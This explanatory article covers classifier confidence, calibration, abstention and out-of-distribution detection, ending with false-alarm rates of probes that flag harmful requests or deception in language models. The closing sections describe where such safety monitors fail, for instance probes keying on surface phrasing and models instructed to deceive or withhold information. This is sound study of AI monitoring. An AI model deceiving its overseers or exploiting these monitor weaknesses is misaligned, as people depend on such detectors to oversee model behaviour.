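# Classifier confidence and abstention on inputs outside the training task, and the limits of novelty detection

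## What do confidence, calibration and abstention mean?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A spam filter chooses between two labels, while an image classifier may choose among a thousand kinds of object. Developers train a classifier on examples whose labels they already know, and these examples and labels define its task. Once in use, it may also receive inputs unrelated to that task. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. A standard classifier would label the selfie as a food because it always returns a prediction. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a drawback where mistakes have serious consequences.

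The selfie is an out-of-task input, meaning one of a kind the classifier never learned to judge. Most papers say "out-of-distribution" (OOD), where the distribution is the statistical source of the training examples. Much of machine learning rests on a closed-set assumption, under which every input belongs to a known class. The open-set assumption, as described in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), allows for classes that were absent from training but can appear in use. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) presents 1,200 such inputs for a text assistant that recognises 150 kinds of request, from money transfers to jokes. "How are my sports teams doing" fits none of the 150, but a plain classifier will pick one anyway, so the user gets an answer to a different question.

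### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a neural-network classifier produces one raw number per label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier receives a photograph of an aeroplane and produces a logit of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". The exponentials of these logits are about 54.6 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05. The probabilities always add up to 1 across the classifier's labels, so no probability is left for "neither". They also depend only on the difference between the logits, so logits of −4 and −7 would give the same 0.95 for "cat".

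A yes-or-no detector usually outputs a single logit z. The logistic function 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts z into the probability that the input has the property the detector should find, such as being a harmful message. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 3 gives 0.95, and a logit of −3 gives 0.05.

Confidence is the probability a classifier assigns to the label it chose. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) uses the word this way, as do most later papers. If a yes-or-no detector gives a 0.05 probability that a message is harmful, its confidence that the message is not harmful is 0.95.

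A threshold turns these probabilities into decisions. An operator might flag every message with a probability of harm above 0.3 to avoid missing cases, or above 0.9 to avoid false alarms. A threshold can also determine when the classifier declines to give a label, which is called abstention or a reject option. The input then usually goes to a person or another system. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for abstaining. In ambiguity rejection, the input lies where the classes overlap, like a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike anything in the training data, like the aeroplane. A minimum confidence works well for the blurred animal, but the classifier will reject the aeroplane only if its confidence happens to be low. Raising the minimum generally lowers the share of inputs the classifier answers (its coverage). The aim is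 to lower its error rate on those inputs (its selective risk).

### Calibration

Any such threshold is easier to choose if the probabilities mean what they appear to mean. A classifier is calibrated when its stated confidence agrees with its actual share of correct answers: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. As Guo and colleagues write it, perfect calibration requires that

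P(label correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Nobody can check this exactly with a finite sample, so researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here is an invented case with 100 photographs of cats and dogs and two bins.

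| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.75 | 40 | 0.60 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.75–1.00 | 60 | 0.90 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.08. If we add 50 photographs of aeroplanes, and the classifier labels each one "cat" or "dog" with confidence 0.9, all 50 labels are wrong. The upper bin now holds 110 predictions with the same 48 correct, so its accuracy falls to 0.44 and the ECE rises to about 0.35, even though the classifier has not changed.

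A classifier's calibration is always relative to a population of inputs. Guo and colleagues assume that training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution, and Yang and colleagues note that calibration concerns in-distribution data only. Calibration can differ between populations even when every input is on topic. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) reports on a model that scored 142,658 online comments for toxicity without training on that task. Its ECE, measured against the share of human raters who called a comment toxic, was 0.25 over the whole collection and 0.33 on natural traffic. Where the model assigned a toxicity probability of 0.97, the average share of raters who called the comment toxic was 0.49.

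A classifier with a low ECE can still be useless. If half the photographs show cats, a program that labels every photograph "cat" with confidence 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the photographs with cats from those without.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

Some unfamiliar inputs still belong to one of the classifier's known classes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the mix of inputs that leaves the relation between input and label the same. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a blurry dog, which is still a dog. For text, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) gives the example of moving from film reviews to book reviews, where "book" replaces "movie" but the words of praise stay much the same. One model in that paper, trained to tell praise from criticism in short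 film reviews, scored 93.8% on those reviews and 94.4% on Yelp reviews of businesses, so rejecting the Yelp reviews as unfamiliar would have discarded correct answers.

Semantic shift, by contrast, introduces classes that are not on the list. Researchers call it near-OOD when the new classes are similar to the old ones, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers, and far-OOD when the content is plainly different. For a classifier of ten everyday animals and vehicles, Zhang and colleagues count pictures of bottles and apples as near, and handwritten digits, textures and scenery as far. Far inputs tend to be easier to detect because, as *COOkeD* (2025) explains, they differ in general appearance as well as in class. The boundary is not sharp, however. For ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 varied classes, Zhang and colleagues could not separate near from far by meaning,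 so they sorted the test collections by how difficult they were for existing detectors.

The most extreme case is wholly unrelated content, such as when a program that rates film reviews receives a sentence that has nothing to do with films. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* leaves out inputs meant for a different task, on the grounds that users usually know what a model is for. That is reasonable for an app with one purpose, but much less so for a safety filter that checks every message on a general service, where people write about anything.

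What counts as unfamiliar also depends on the task. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2019) gives the example of a kitchen with a bed in the middle. This scene is an anomaly for a scene classifier, but an object recogniser should simply report the bed.

### Measuring errors on unfamiliar input

The most direct measure is the false-confidence rate, the share of out-of-task inputs to which the classifier gives a wrong label with confidence at or above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.9 and a cat-or-dog classifier labels 70 of 200 aeroplanes with at least that confidence, the rate is 35%. Raising the threshold can lower the rate but never increase it, so the rate is hard to interpret without the threshold.

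Published comparisons more often use FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treats in-task inputs as the positives. The tester sets the threshold so that 95% of in-task inputs pass, then measures the share of out-of-task inputs that also pass. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. The average FPR@95 was over 60% for scores based on the classifiers' own outputs, such as confidence.

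FPR@95 has two definitions in the literature. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) follows Liang and colleagues, but Zhang and colleagues count out-of-task inputs as positive. Their FPR@95 is the share of in-task inputs rejected when the threshold catches 95% of out-of-task inputs. A value of 40% therefore means that 40% of out-of-task inputs are accepted under Liang and colleagues' convention, but that 40% of in-task inputs are rejected under Zhang and colleagues' convention. The figures below follow Liang and colleagues unless the text says otherwise.

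AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a score ranks a random positive above a random negative, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.6 and two negatives score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) points out that swapping the positive and negative classes leaves the AUROC unchanged if the scores are also negated.

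They also warn that AUROC is not ideal when one class is far more common than the other. If the number of negatives grows tenfold, the AUROC stays the same, but the number of false alarms at any given threshold also grows tenfold. Ahmed and Courville don't report AUROC because it looks too optimistic when the positives are rare and are what people want to find.

### When "absent" is the right answer

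A cat-or-dog classifier is wrong whichever label it gives an aeroplane, but a yes-or-no detector can be correct on content unrelated to its training. If a detector of harmful messages labels a soup recipe "not harmful", the label is correct, even though the detector learned nothing about recipes. When unrelated content lacks the attribute being detected, only a confident "present" counts towards the false-confidence rate. FPR@95 counts every outside input that passes the threshold, whatever label it then receives.

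*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) contains a test of this kind. It presents a detector that uses a language model's internal activations to identify harmful prompts, and runs it on seven collections of harmless prompts, including mathematics, code and general instructions. With each of four language models, the detector flagged fewer than 1.5% of the prompts on average. It flagged none of the code or school mathematics, and about 3% to 6% of the general instructions in the Alpaca collection. These rates are low, but a detector that answered "not harmful" to everything would flag nothing, so judging the detector also requires the share of harmful prompts it catches. Content unrelated to the training task can also have the attribute being detected, in which case a confident "absent" is a false negative.

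### Three questions

Much confusion in this field comes from treating three questions about an input as one: which label fits it best, whether it is the kind of input the classifier was trained to classify, and whether it has the attribute.

Softmax confidence concerns which label to choose, on the assumption that one of the labels fits. Hendrycks and Gimpel distinguished predicting whether a classifier will err from predicting whether an input comes from another distribution, but they used the same confidence score for both. Li and colleagues argue that using one score for both is a mistake in principle. For example, an ImageNet classifier can be uncertain how to label a photograph with several objects, even though the photograph comes from ImageNet. When they used the classifier's uncertainty to distinguish such photographs from images of classes outside ImageNet, the AUROC was only around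 0.6.

Novelty detection tests whether an input is of the kind a classifier learned from by scoring how much it differs from a reference collection. It doesn't need labels for the attribute the classifier is trained to detect. Anomaly detection and outlier detection are closely related, and Yang and colleagues devote much of their survey to distinguishing them. An input can be familiar or novel whether or not it has the attribute. Suppose a detector of harmful messages was trained on customer-support chats. A question about a bill is familiar and harmless, a threat against the support agent is familiar and harmful, a soup recipe is unfamiliar and harmless, and a threat written as a poem is unfamiliar and harmful.

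For example, a harm detector trained on customer support chats might receive 10,000 messages. Of these, 8,000 are support chats like those in its training data, and some are harmful. The other 2,000 are unrelated to customer support, and none are harmful. The correct answer for all 2,000 is "absent", so a false-confidence rate of 1% adds 20 false alarms and a rate of 10% adds 200. A perfect novelty detector would flag exactly those 2,000 messages and therefore find none of the harmful ones.

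## Why are classifiers confident about inputs outside their task?

A cat-or-dog classifier has to label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog, but it could assign each label a probability of 0.5. High confidence comes partly from how the network turns features into probabilities and partly from which features it learns.

### No label for "none of these"

Softmax probabilities add up to 1, so confidence with K labels can't fall below 1/K, its value when all the logits are equal. For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 labels, the minimum is 0.001, so softmax allows very low confidence. But *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) reports that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get a low enough probability for every label to be rejected by a threshold.

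Training pushes classifiers toward high confidence. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so it keeps falling as the correct label's logit rises further above the others. Networks therefore learn to produce large gaps between logits, and the exponentials in softmax turn these gaps into probabilities near 1. With 1,000 labels, a logit that is 10 above all the others gives a confidence of 0.96, whether or not the input belongs to that class.

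Softmax also ignores whether the logits are high or low overall. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests plant-disease classifiers, replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so that each class's output depends only on its own logit. If an image of an aeroplane had logits of −4 for "cat" and −7 for "dog", separate logistic outputs would be 0.02 and 0.001, and the classifier could reject both classes. The change helps only when the logits for an input outside the task are low. With logits of 4 and 1, the outputs would be 0.98 and 0.73.

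Bendale and Boult's remedy, OpenMax, was an early attempt to add an "unknown" label without training on unknown images. For each class, they averaged the logits of the correctly classified training images to get a typical pattern of scores. An image of a shark, for example, also raises the scores for whales and large fish. They then fitted a statistical model of extreme values to the 20 largest distances of these images from their class's pattern. For a new image, OpenMax lowers the scores of the ten top-ranked classes according to how extreme the image's distance from each class's pattern is, and adds the amount removed to the score for "unknown".

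OpenMax was tested on 80,000 images: 50,000 from ImageNet's known classes, 15,000 from other classes, and 15,000 unrecognisable synthetic images that classifiers label with high confidence. It handled 3,450 more images correctly than the best softmax threshold did, or about 4 percentage points more. It tended to miss unknown classes that resemble known ones, such as an unfamiliar kind of shark, because their patterns of scores are similar to those of the known classes.

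### What a linear output layer measures

The last layer of a network multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In an invented cat-or-dog classifier with only two features, x₁ and x₂, the logit for "cat" minus the logit for "dog" is 2x₁ − x₂, and a positive difference means "cat".

| Input | Features (x₁, x₂) | Logit difference | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | (2, 1) | 3 | cat | 95.3% |
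| Typical dog | (0, 3) | −3 | dog | 95.3% |
| Aeroplane | (3, 1) | 5 | cat | 99.3% |
| Aeroplane, features doubled | (6, 2) | 10 | cat | over 99.99% |
| Very distant outsider | (102, 201) | 3 | cat | 95.3% |
| Outsider on the boundary | (1, 2) | 0 | tie | 50% |

The aeroplane gets a higher confidence than a typical cat because it lies further from the boundary between the two labels. Its distance from the training examples doesn't affect this confidence. The very distant outsider is more than 200 units from any typical cat or dog, but it lies in a direction along which the logit difference doesn't change, so its confidence matches that of an ordinary cat. An outsider's confidence depends on which features it triggers, and one that lands on the boundary gets 50%.

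Larger networks have many more feature directions that don't affect confidence. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, and C labels have at most C − 1 independent differences. ResNet-50, a common image network, computes 2,048 features. With ten labels, at most nine directions among those features affect the confidence, and at least 2,039 have no effect.

### The ReLU theorem

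Doubling the features in the example above pushed confidence towards 1. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up the input has the same effect on a broad class of networks with ReLU units. These units replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged.

A ReLU network is piecewise affine. Its input space splits into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and within region r the logits are f(x) = Vʳx + aʳ, for a fixed matrix Vʳ and vector aʳ. The theorem assumes that no Vʳ has two identical rows, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very weak. Then for almost every input x and every ε > 0, there is a factor α > 0 and a class k such that

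softmaxₖ(f(αx)) ≥ 1 − ε,

and the confidence tends to 1 as α grows.

The proof follows the input as α increases. The point αx moves along a straight ray from the origin. Each region is convex, so a ray that leaves a region can't return to it, and because there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one. From there on, each logit is a straight line in α with slope ⟨vₖ, x⟩, where vₖ is row k of that region's matrix. For almost every x, one slope is larger than all the others. The confidence in that class k is

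1 / (1 + Σⱼ≠ₖ exp(α⟨vⱼ − vₖ, x⟩ + aⱼ − aₖ)),

and every exponential shrinks to zero as α grows. Dividing all the logits by a constant only slows this down, and no confidence threshold below 1 can reject such inputs.

Softmax alone does not cause high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of similarities to the training examples. Far from the training data, all the similarities approach zero, so the logits converge to the same value and the confidence approaches 1/K for K classes.

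The theorem concerns unbounded inputs, and most real inputs are bounded. Pixels have a maximum brightness, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, and text comes from a fixed vocabulary, so nobody can multiply a sentence by ten. The theorem therefore gives no rate of confident errors on ordinary unrelated photographs or messages. The construction behind it can still cause trouble within the permitted range. Hein and colleagues scaled up random-noise images until four image classifiers reached 99.9% confidence, which took median factors between 1.5 and 28. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images kept a confidence above 95%. (Training designed to lower confidence on noise usually raised the factor needed, but couldn't remove the effect.)

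The proof also requires the network to be piecewise affine. Many current architectures are not, for instance because they use layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single layer normalisation step keeps the expected output bounded however far the input moves, for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. In their small experiments, the outputs of ordinary ReLU networks continued in a straight line outside the training range, while those of networks with layer normalisation levelled off. Bounded logits can still produce high confidence, since a bound of 10 on the logit difference allows a confidence of over 99.99%.

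### Features that training gives no reason to learn

Extreme inputs are only part of the explanation, because an ordinary input from outside the task can also produce familiar features. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) show why with a small linear model in *Beyond the Class Subspace*. Each input is x = y·a + s, where y is the label (+1 or −1), a is the direction that separates the classes, and s is variation unrelated to the label. The model computes features Ax, and training minimises the classification loss plus a penalty on the size of A. Any part of A that responds to directions perpendicular to a increases the penalty without improving classification, so the best A ignores those directions. An outside input that differs from a training input only in those directions therefore has the same features.

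Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, had already made a more general argument from information theory. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help tell one disease from another. A network that compresses its input as far as the task allows will therefore keep no information about whether an image is an X-ray. Their example is a classifier that ignores colour and labels Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur.

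Real networks don't compress that completely. The 2026 paper examined networks trained on eight narrow image collections, including satellite photographs and tissue samples. For six of them, the features varied in roughly as many directions as there were classes, out of 2,048 available. Outsiders usually produced somewhat more activity than insiders in the remaining directions, which the output layer barely reads. A score that does use them is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features h lie from the nearest class average μ꜀, relative to the usual spread Σ of the features:

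D(h) = min over classes c of (h − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ꜀).

On images from unrelated collections, this distance had an average AUROC of 0.91, against 0.81 for softmax confidence. It reached 0.996 with features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network not trained on the narrow task. The images therefore contained the information needed to recognise them as outside the task, and the specialised networks had lost part of it.

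Sometimes a network's features contain almost nothing that distinguishes a new class from the classes it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained a network that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Features such as fur or legs are enough to separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks, but dogs share them, so the task didn't require the network to learn features that separate cats from dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance distinguished dogs from in-task images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

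Networks with 1,000 training classes have a milder version of the problem. Li and colleagues took features from several ImageNet networks and trained a linear classifier on examples of both ImageNet images and outside images. No detector has examples of the outside images in practice, but even this classifier couldn't fully separate some of the outside collections from ImageNet. Mahalanobis distance did worse, partly because it counts many features that don't distinguish the outside images. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one outside collection made detection worse on others, so a developer would need to know in advance which outside images to expect.

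### Uncertainty about the label and uncertainty about membership

Li and colleagues' objection to detecting outsiders by confidence rests on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Label uncertainty is doubt about which known label fits an input, while membership uncertainty is doubt about whether the input belongs to the task at all. Probability theory connects them:

P(label k | x) = P(label k | x, in task) × P(in task | x).

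A softmax classifier is trained only on in-task examples, so it estimates the probability of each class assuming that the input belongs to one of them. Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier gives a photograph of an aeroplane 0.99 for "cat", and the probability that the photograph shows any cat or dog is 0.001. The probability that it shows a cat is then 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.001, but the classifier isn't trained to estimate the second factor.

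A classifier can be confident about inputs outside its task and unsure about inputs within it. When Li and colleagues trained a small network to separate cars from trucks, it labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it gave real trucks. An ImageNet network was as confident about pictures of striped patterns, which match none of its classes, as about ImageNet photographs. The ImageNet photographs with several objects, mentioned earlier, belong to the task, but low confidence makes them look unknown. A high confidence threshold therefore rejects many valid but ambiguous images, while a low one accepts more inputs from outside the task.

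One possible way to detect inputs outside the task is to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little training data to settle the network's parameters. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty disappears with unlimited in-task data, even though inputs outside the task still exist. In their test with three classes, adding training data made this detection method perform worse.

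### Why confidence still carries some information

Softmax confidence usually separates inputs within the task from those outside it much better than chance, which would give an AUROC of about 0.5. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, collected AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.99, and found that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. Hein and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.85, within that range, for a classifier of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers.

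Pearce and colleagues explain this by treating a deep network as a filter for the features that distinguish its classes. An unrelated image usually contains fewer of these features, or contains them in unusual combinations. Under some simplifying assumptions, they write the confidence as

1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−s(1/(K − 1) + c))),

where s is the strength of the features and c, which is at most 1, is how closely their combination matches the most similar class. With ten labels, strong features in a familiar combination (s = 8, c = 1) give a confidence of 99.9%. Weaker features in a less familiar combination (s = 4, c = 0.5) give 56%. To test the idea, Pearce and colleagues showed a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white patterns. Those with the highest confidence contained shapes that resembled digits.

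Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar pattern in image and text networks. As inputs became less like the training data, the inputs' features shrank in the later layers. The networks' constant terms then dominated, and the predictions moved towards the overall mix of labels in the training data. This result and the ReLU theorem concern different changes to the input, so they don't conflict. Magnifying an image strengthens its features, while rotating it or adding noise tends to weaken them. Kang and colleagues also report exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

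This result is less reassuring for detectors of rare attributes. Most of the tests used altered or restyled versions of familiar classes, such as sketches of objects, rather than wholly unrelated content. Predicting the overall mix of labels is also cautious only if the labels are fairly balanced. If 95% of a harm detector's training messages are harmless, a drift towards the training mix gives an unfamiliar message a 0.95 probability of being harmless, even if it is a threat.

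Pearce and colleagues also estimated how much each failure contributes. They trained networks on five standard image collections and tested each network on the other four. On average, an uncertainty score computed from the softmax probabilities fell 11.6 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC. They attributed 7.4 points to feature overlap and 4.2 to inputs from outside the task whose features fall in high-confidence regions. The split is approximate, because they attributed to overlap every error that their density model, a statistical model of where the training features lie, failed to correct. In networks pretrained on ImageNet, overlap almost vanished and softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 0.99. These tests were easy, though, because the collections were as different as satellite images, pets and flowers.

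A classifier's scores can be useful for detecting inputs outside its task, even though Li and colleagues are right that the training objective doesn't guarantee this. They call such detection with ordinary classifiers "a wholly misspecified enterprise", and their examples of dogs and striped patterns show that the failures can be severe. But they also describe simple softmax confidence as highly competitive with newer methods and accept that broad pre-training generally helps. How useful a score is depends on which outside inputs it has to detect. In the 2026 tests on narrow image collections, Mahalanobis distance clearly beat confidence on unrelated images. On classes held out from the same collection, the two performed about equally, with an AUROC of 0.73 for confidence and 0.72 for Mahalanobis distance. The DINOv2 features that had been nearly perfect on unrelated images reached only 0.62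 on the held-out classes.

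## How often do detectors give confident false answers on unrelated content?

Published rates range from 0% to 100%. Detectors differ in quality, but much of the spread comes from each study's choice of threshold, test data, and definition of an error.

The best-known figure from 2016 is a mean confidence of 91%, which Hendrycks and Gimpel measured when they gave images of random noise to a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The network averaged 86% on real digits that it misread. The mean doesn't determine what share of the noise images exceeded a given threshold. If every noise image had a confidence of exactly 91%, a threshold of 90% would accept all of them and a threshold of 95% would accept none. The network was usually more confident about real digits than about noise, so confidence still separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90. Confidence was much lower in a test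 on text, where a classifier trained to sort film reviews into positive and negative averaged 62% on product reviews. The minimum possible with two classes is 50%.

### Image and language classifiers

In the FPR@95 tests mentioned earlier, Li and colleagues gave 14 ImageNet classifiers outside images from three collections: objects from classes that ImageNet's labels don't cover, close-up textures, and nature photographs. With confidence as the score, an average of 66.5% of the outside images passed. An uninformative score would pass 95% of them, the same rate as for ImageNet images, so confidence helped somewhat.

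The rate depended on both the network and the outside images. With ResNet-18, a small network, 83% of the new objects and 71% of the textures passed. With a far larger network pretrained on internet-scale data, 56% of the new objects and 48% of the textures passed.

A threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet photographs must accept many ambiguous ones, so it may be well below 0.9. The two-thirds of outside images that passed it therefore didn't necessarily receive high confidence.

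Li and colleagues ran the same test on BART, a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It classified 96.3% of in-task pairs correctly. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions, 95% to 96% of inputs passed, depending on the score used, a result no better than chance. On QNLI, which pairs questions with Wikipedia sentences, 83% to 88% passed according to the paper's results table, but over 92% according to its main text.

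The QNLI figure is lower but more worrying, because BART wasn't trained for the QNLI task, which is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so BART may well have labelled many of the accepted SNLI pairs correctly.

### Detectors of harmful requests

Any error that a detector of harmful requests makes on harmless content is a false alarm. Many recent detectors are probes, simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of a larger model. They need little extra computation because the larger model computes those activations anyway.

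Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven language models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned from up to 500 harmless instructions from Alpaca and up to 500 harmful requests from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out examples from the same collections. When tested on Dolly, another collection of ordinary harmless requests, the probes flagged between 4.8% and 20.8% of them as harmful.

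The false alarm rate depended heavily on the choice of harmful training examples. Probes trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged 5% to 11% of the Dolly instructions, while those trained with BeaverTailsEval flagged 12% to 21%. BeaverTailsEval gave the higher rate for all seven language models. Larger models didn't reliably reduce false alarms, and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma produced more than the 4-billion one. But when Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether each request was harmful, the models labelled at least 99.8% of the Alpaca and Dolly instructions harmless.

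False alarms were far more common on harmless questions that contain alarming words. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, a collection designed to test for this. One example is "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the probes also relied on the form of a request. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length the same, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that had learned to detect harmfulness should label the new version harmless. Across three language models, four collections of harmful requests and two harmless training sets, the probes flagged 63% to 92% of these rewrites as harmful.

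GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless rewrites, keeping their meaning but changing their sentence patterns. With Alpaca as the harmless training set, the false-alarm rates were:

| Language model | Source of the requests | Harmless rewrites flagged | Flagged after rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4b | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
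| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The requests were harmless both before and after rephrasing, so the drop must come from the wording. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the typical phrasing of the harmful collections. They also trained a simpler classifier that uses only counts of words and short word sequences, not a language model's activations. Its in-task accuracy was between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. An in-task score of 98% is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects harmfulness, since word counts alone can score nearly as high.

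The size of the effect is less certain. GPT-4o had instructions to choose replacements that resemble the original words, which produced odd phrases such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Natural harmless requests might set off fewer false alarms. A language model also generated the Alpaca instructions, so rephrasing by GPT-4o may have moved the requests towards the style that the probes had learned to treat as harmless, though that style would also be a surface cue.

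Probes with broader training data and carefully chosen thresholds can have much lower false-alarm rates. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes designed to detect cyberattack requests in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the probes were trained on short prompts and conversations, including ordinary user traffic and harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The team set each probe's threshold on separate data by minimising a weighted average of errors. A false alarm on an ordinary prompt counted 25 times as much as one on a harmless security question, because the team considered occasional false alarms on those questions acceptable.

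The table gives false-alarm rates for three of the probes, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to classify the prompts itself.

| Classifier | Ordinary coding prompts | Harmless security questions | Harmless security conversations | Very long coding prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe selected by the team | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 0.5% |
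| Probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 6.0% | 9.8% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 0.7% |

At the same threshold, the selected probe flagged security conversations at 16 times the rate of ordinary coding prompts. The rate for conversations is imprecise because the sample appears to be small. Every percentage that Kramár and colleagues report for it is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that it contained 61 conversations and that the probe flagged seven. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar gap between ordinary prompts and security topics, so the problem isn't limited to probes.

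The 82.1% shows that an apparently minor change to the input can make a detector unreliable. The team made the very long prompts by adding code repositories to ordinary coding prompts, for an average of over 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A probe that relies only on the highest-scoring tokens has many more chances to find a high score by accident in a prompt that long.

Wang and colleagues say that probes inherently rely on surface patterns. The Gemini results suggest that training data and thresholds also matter a lot, since every Gemini probe flagged fewer than 2% of ordinary coding prompts. But the two papers used different prompts, language models and definitions of harm, so the gap between their rates doesn't measure the benefit of broader training.

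### Detectors of deception

Other probes are meant to detect deception by a language model. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard method for training them. A language model is given the same factual statement twice as its own response, once after being instructed to be honest and once after being instructed to be deceptive. The probe is trained to distinguish the resulting activations.

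This standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction as deceptive. In another case, a language model was told to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving out information. The model answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the probe still flagged the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag a truthful answer when the role calls for a lie.

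They then trained separate probes for 16 types of deception, such as evasion, bluffing and concealment, by changing the pair of instructions. They tested the probes on ten collections of honest and deceptive responses from Gemma 2 9B. The mean AUROC was 0.689 for the standard probe and 0.721 for the best single replacement. The mean rose to 0.797 when they picked the best type-specific probe for each collection. The largest gain was on a collection in which the model is under pressure to lie about facts it knows. The standard probe's AUROC there was 0.374, so it usually scored honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones. A probe for dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697.

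The 0.797 is probably too favourable, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each collection after seeing the results. They also generated test responses for each type of deception, so they knew in advance which probe should fit. The matched probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types, but was among the top three probes for only eight. Matching a probe to one type of deception therefore tends to work better than using a universal probe, but an operator has to know which type to look for.

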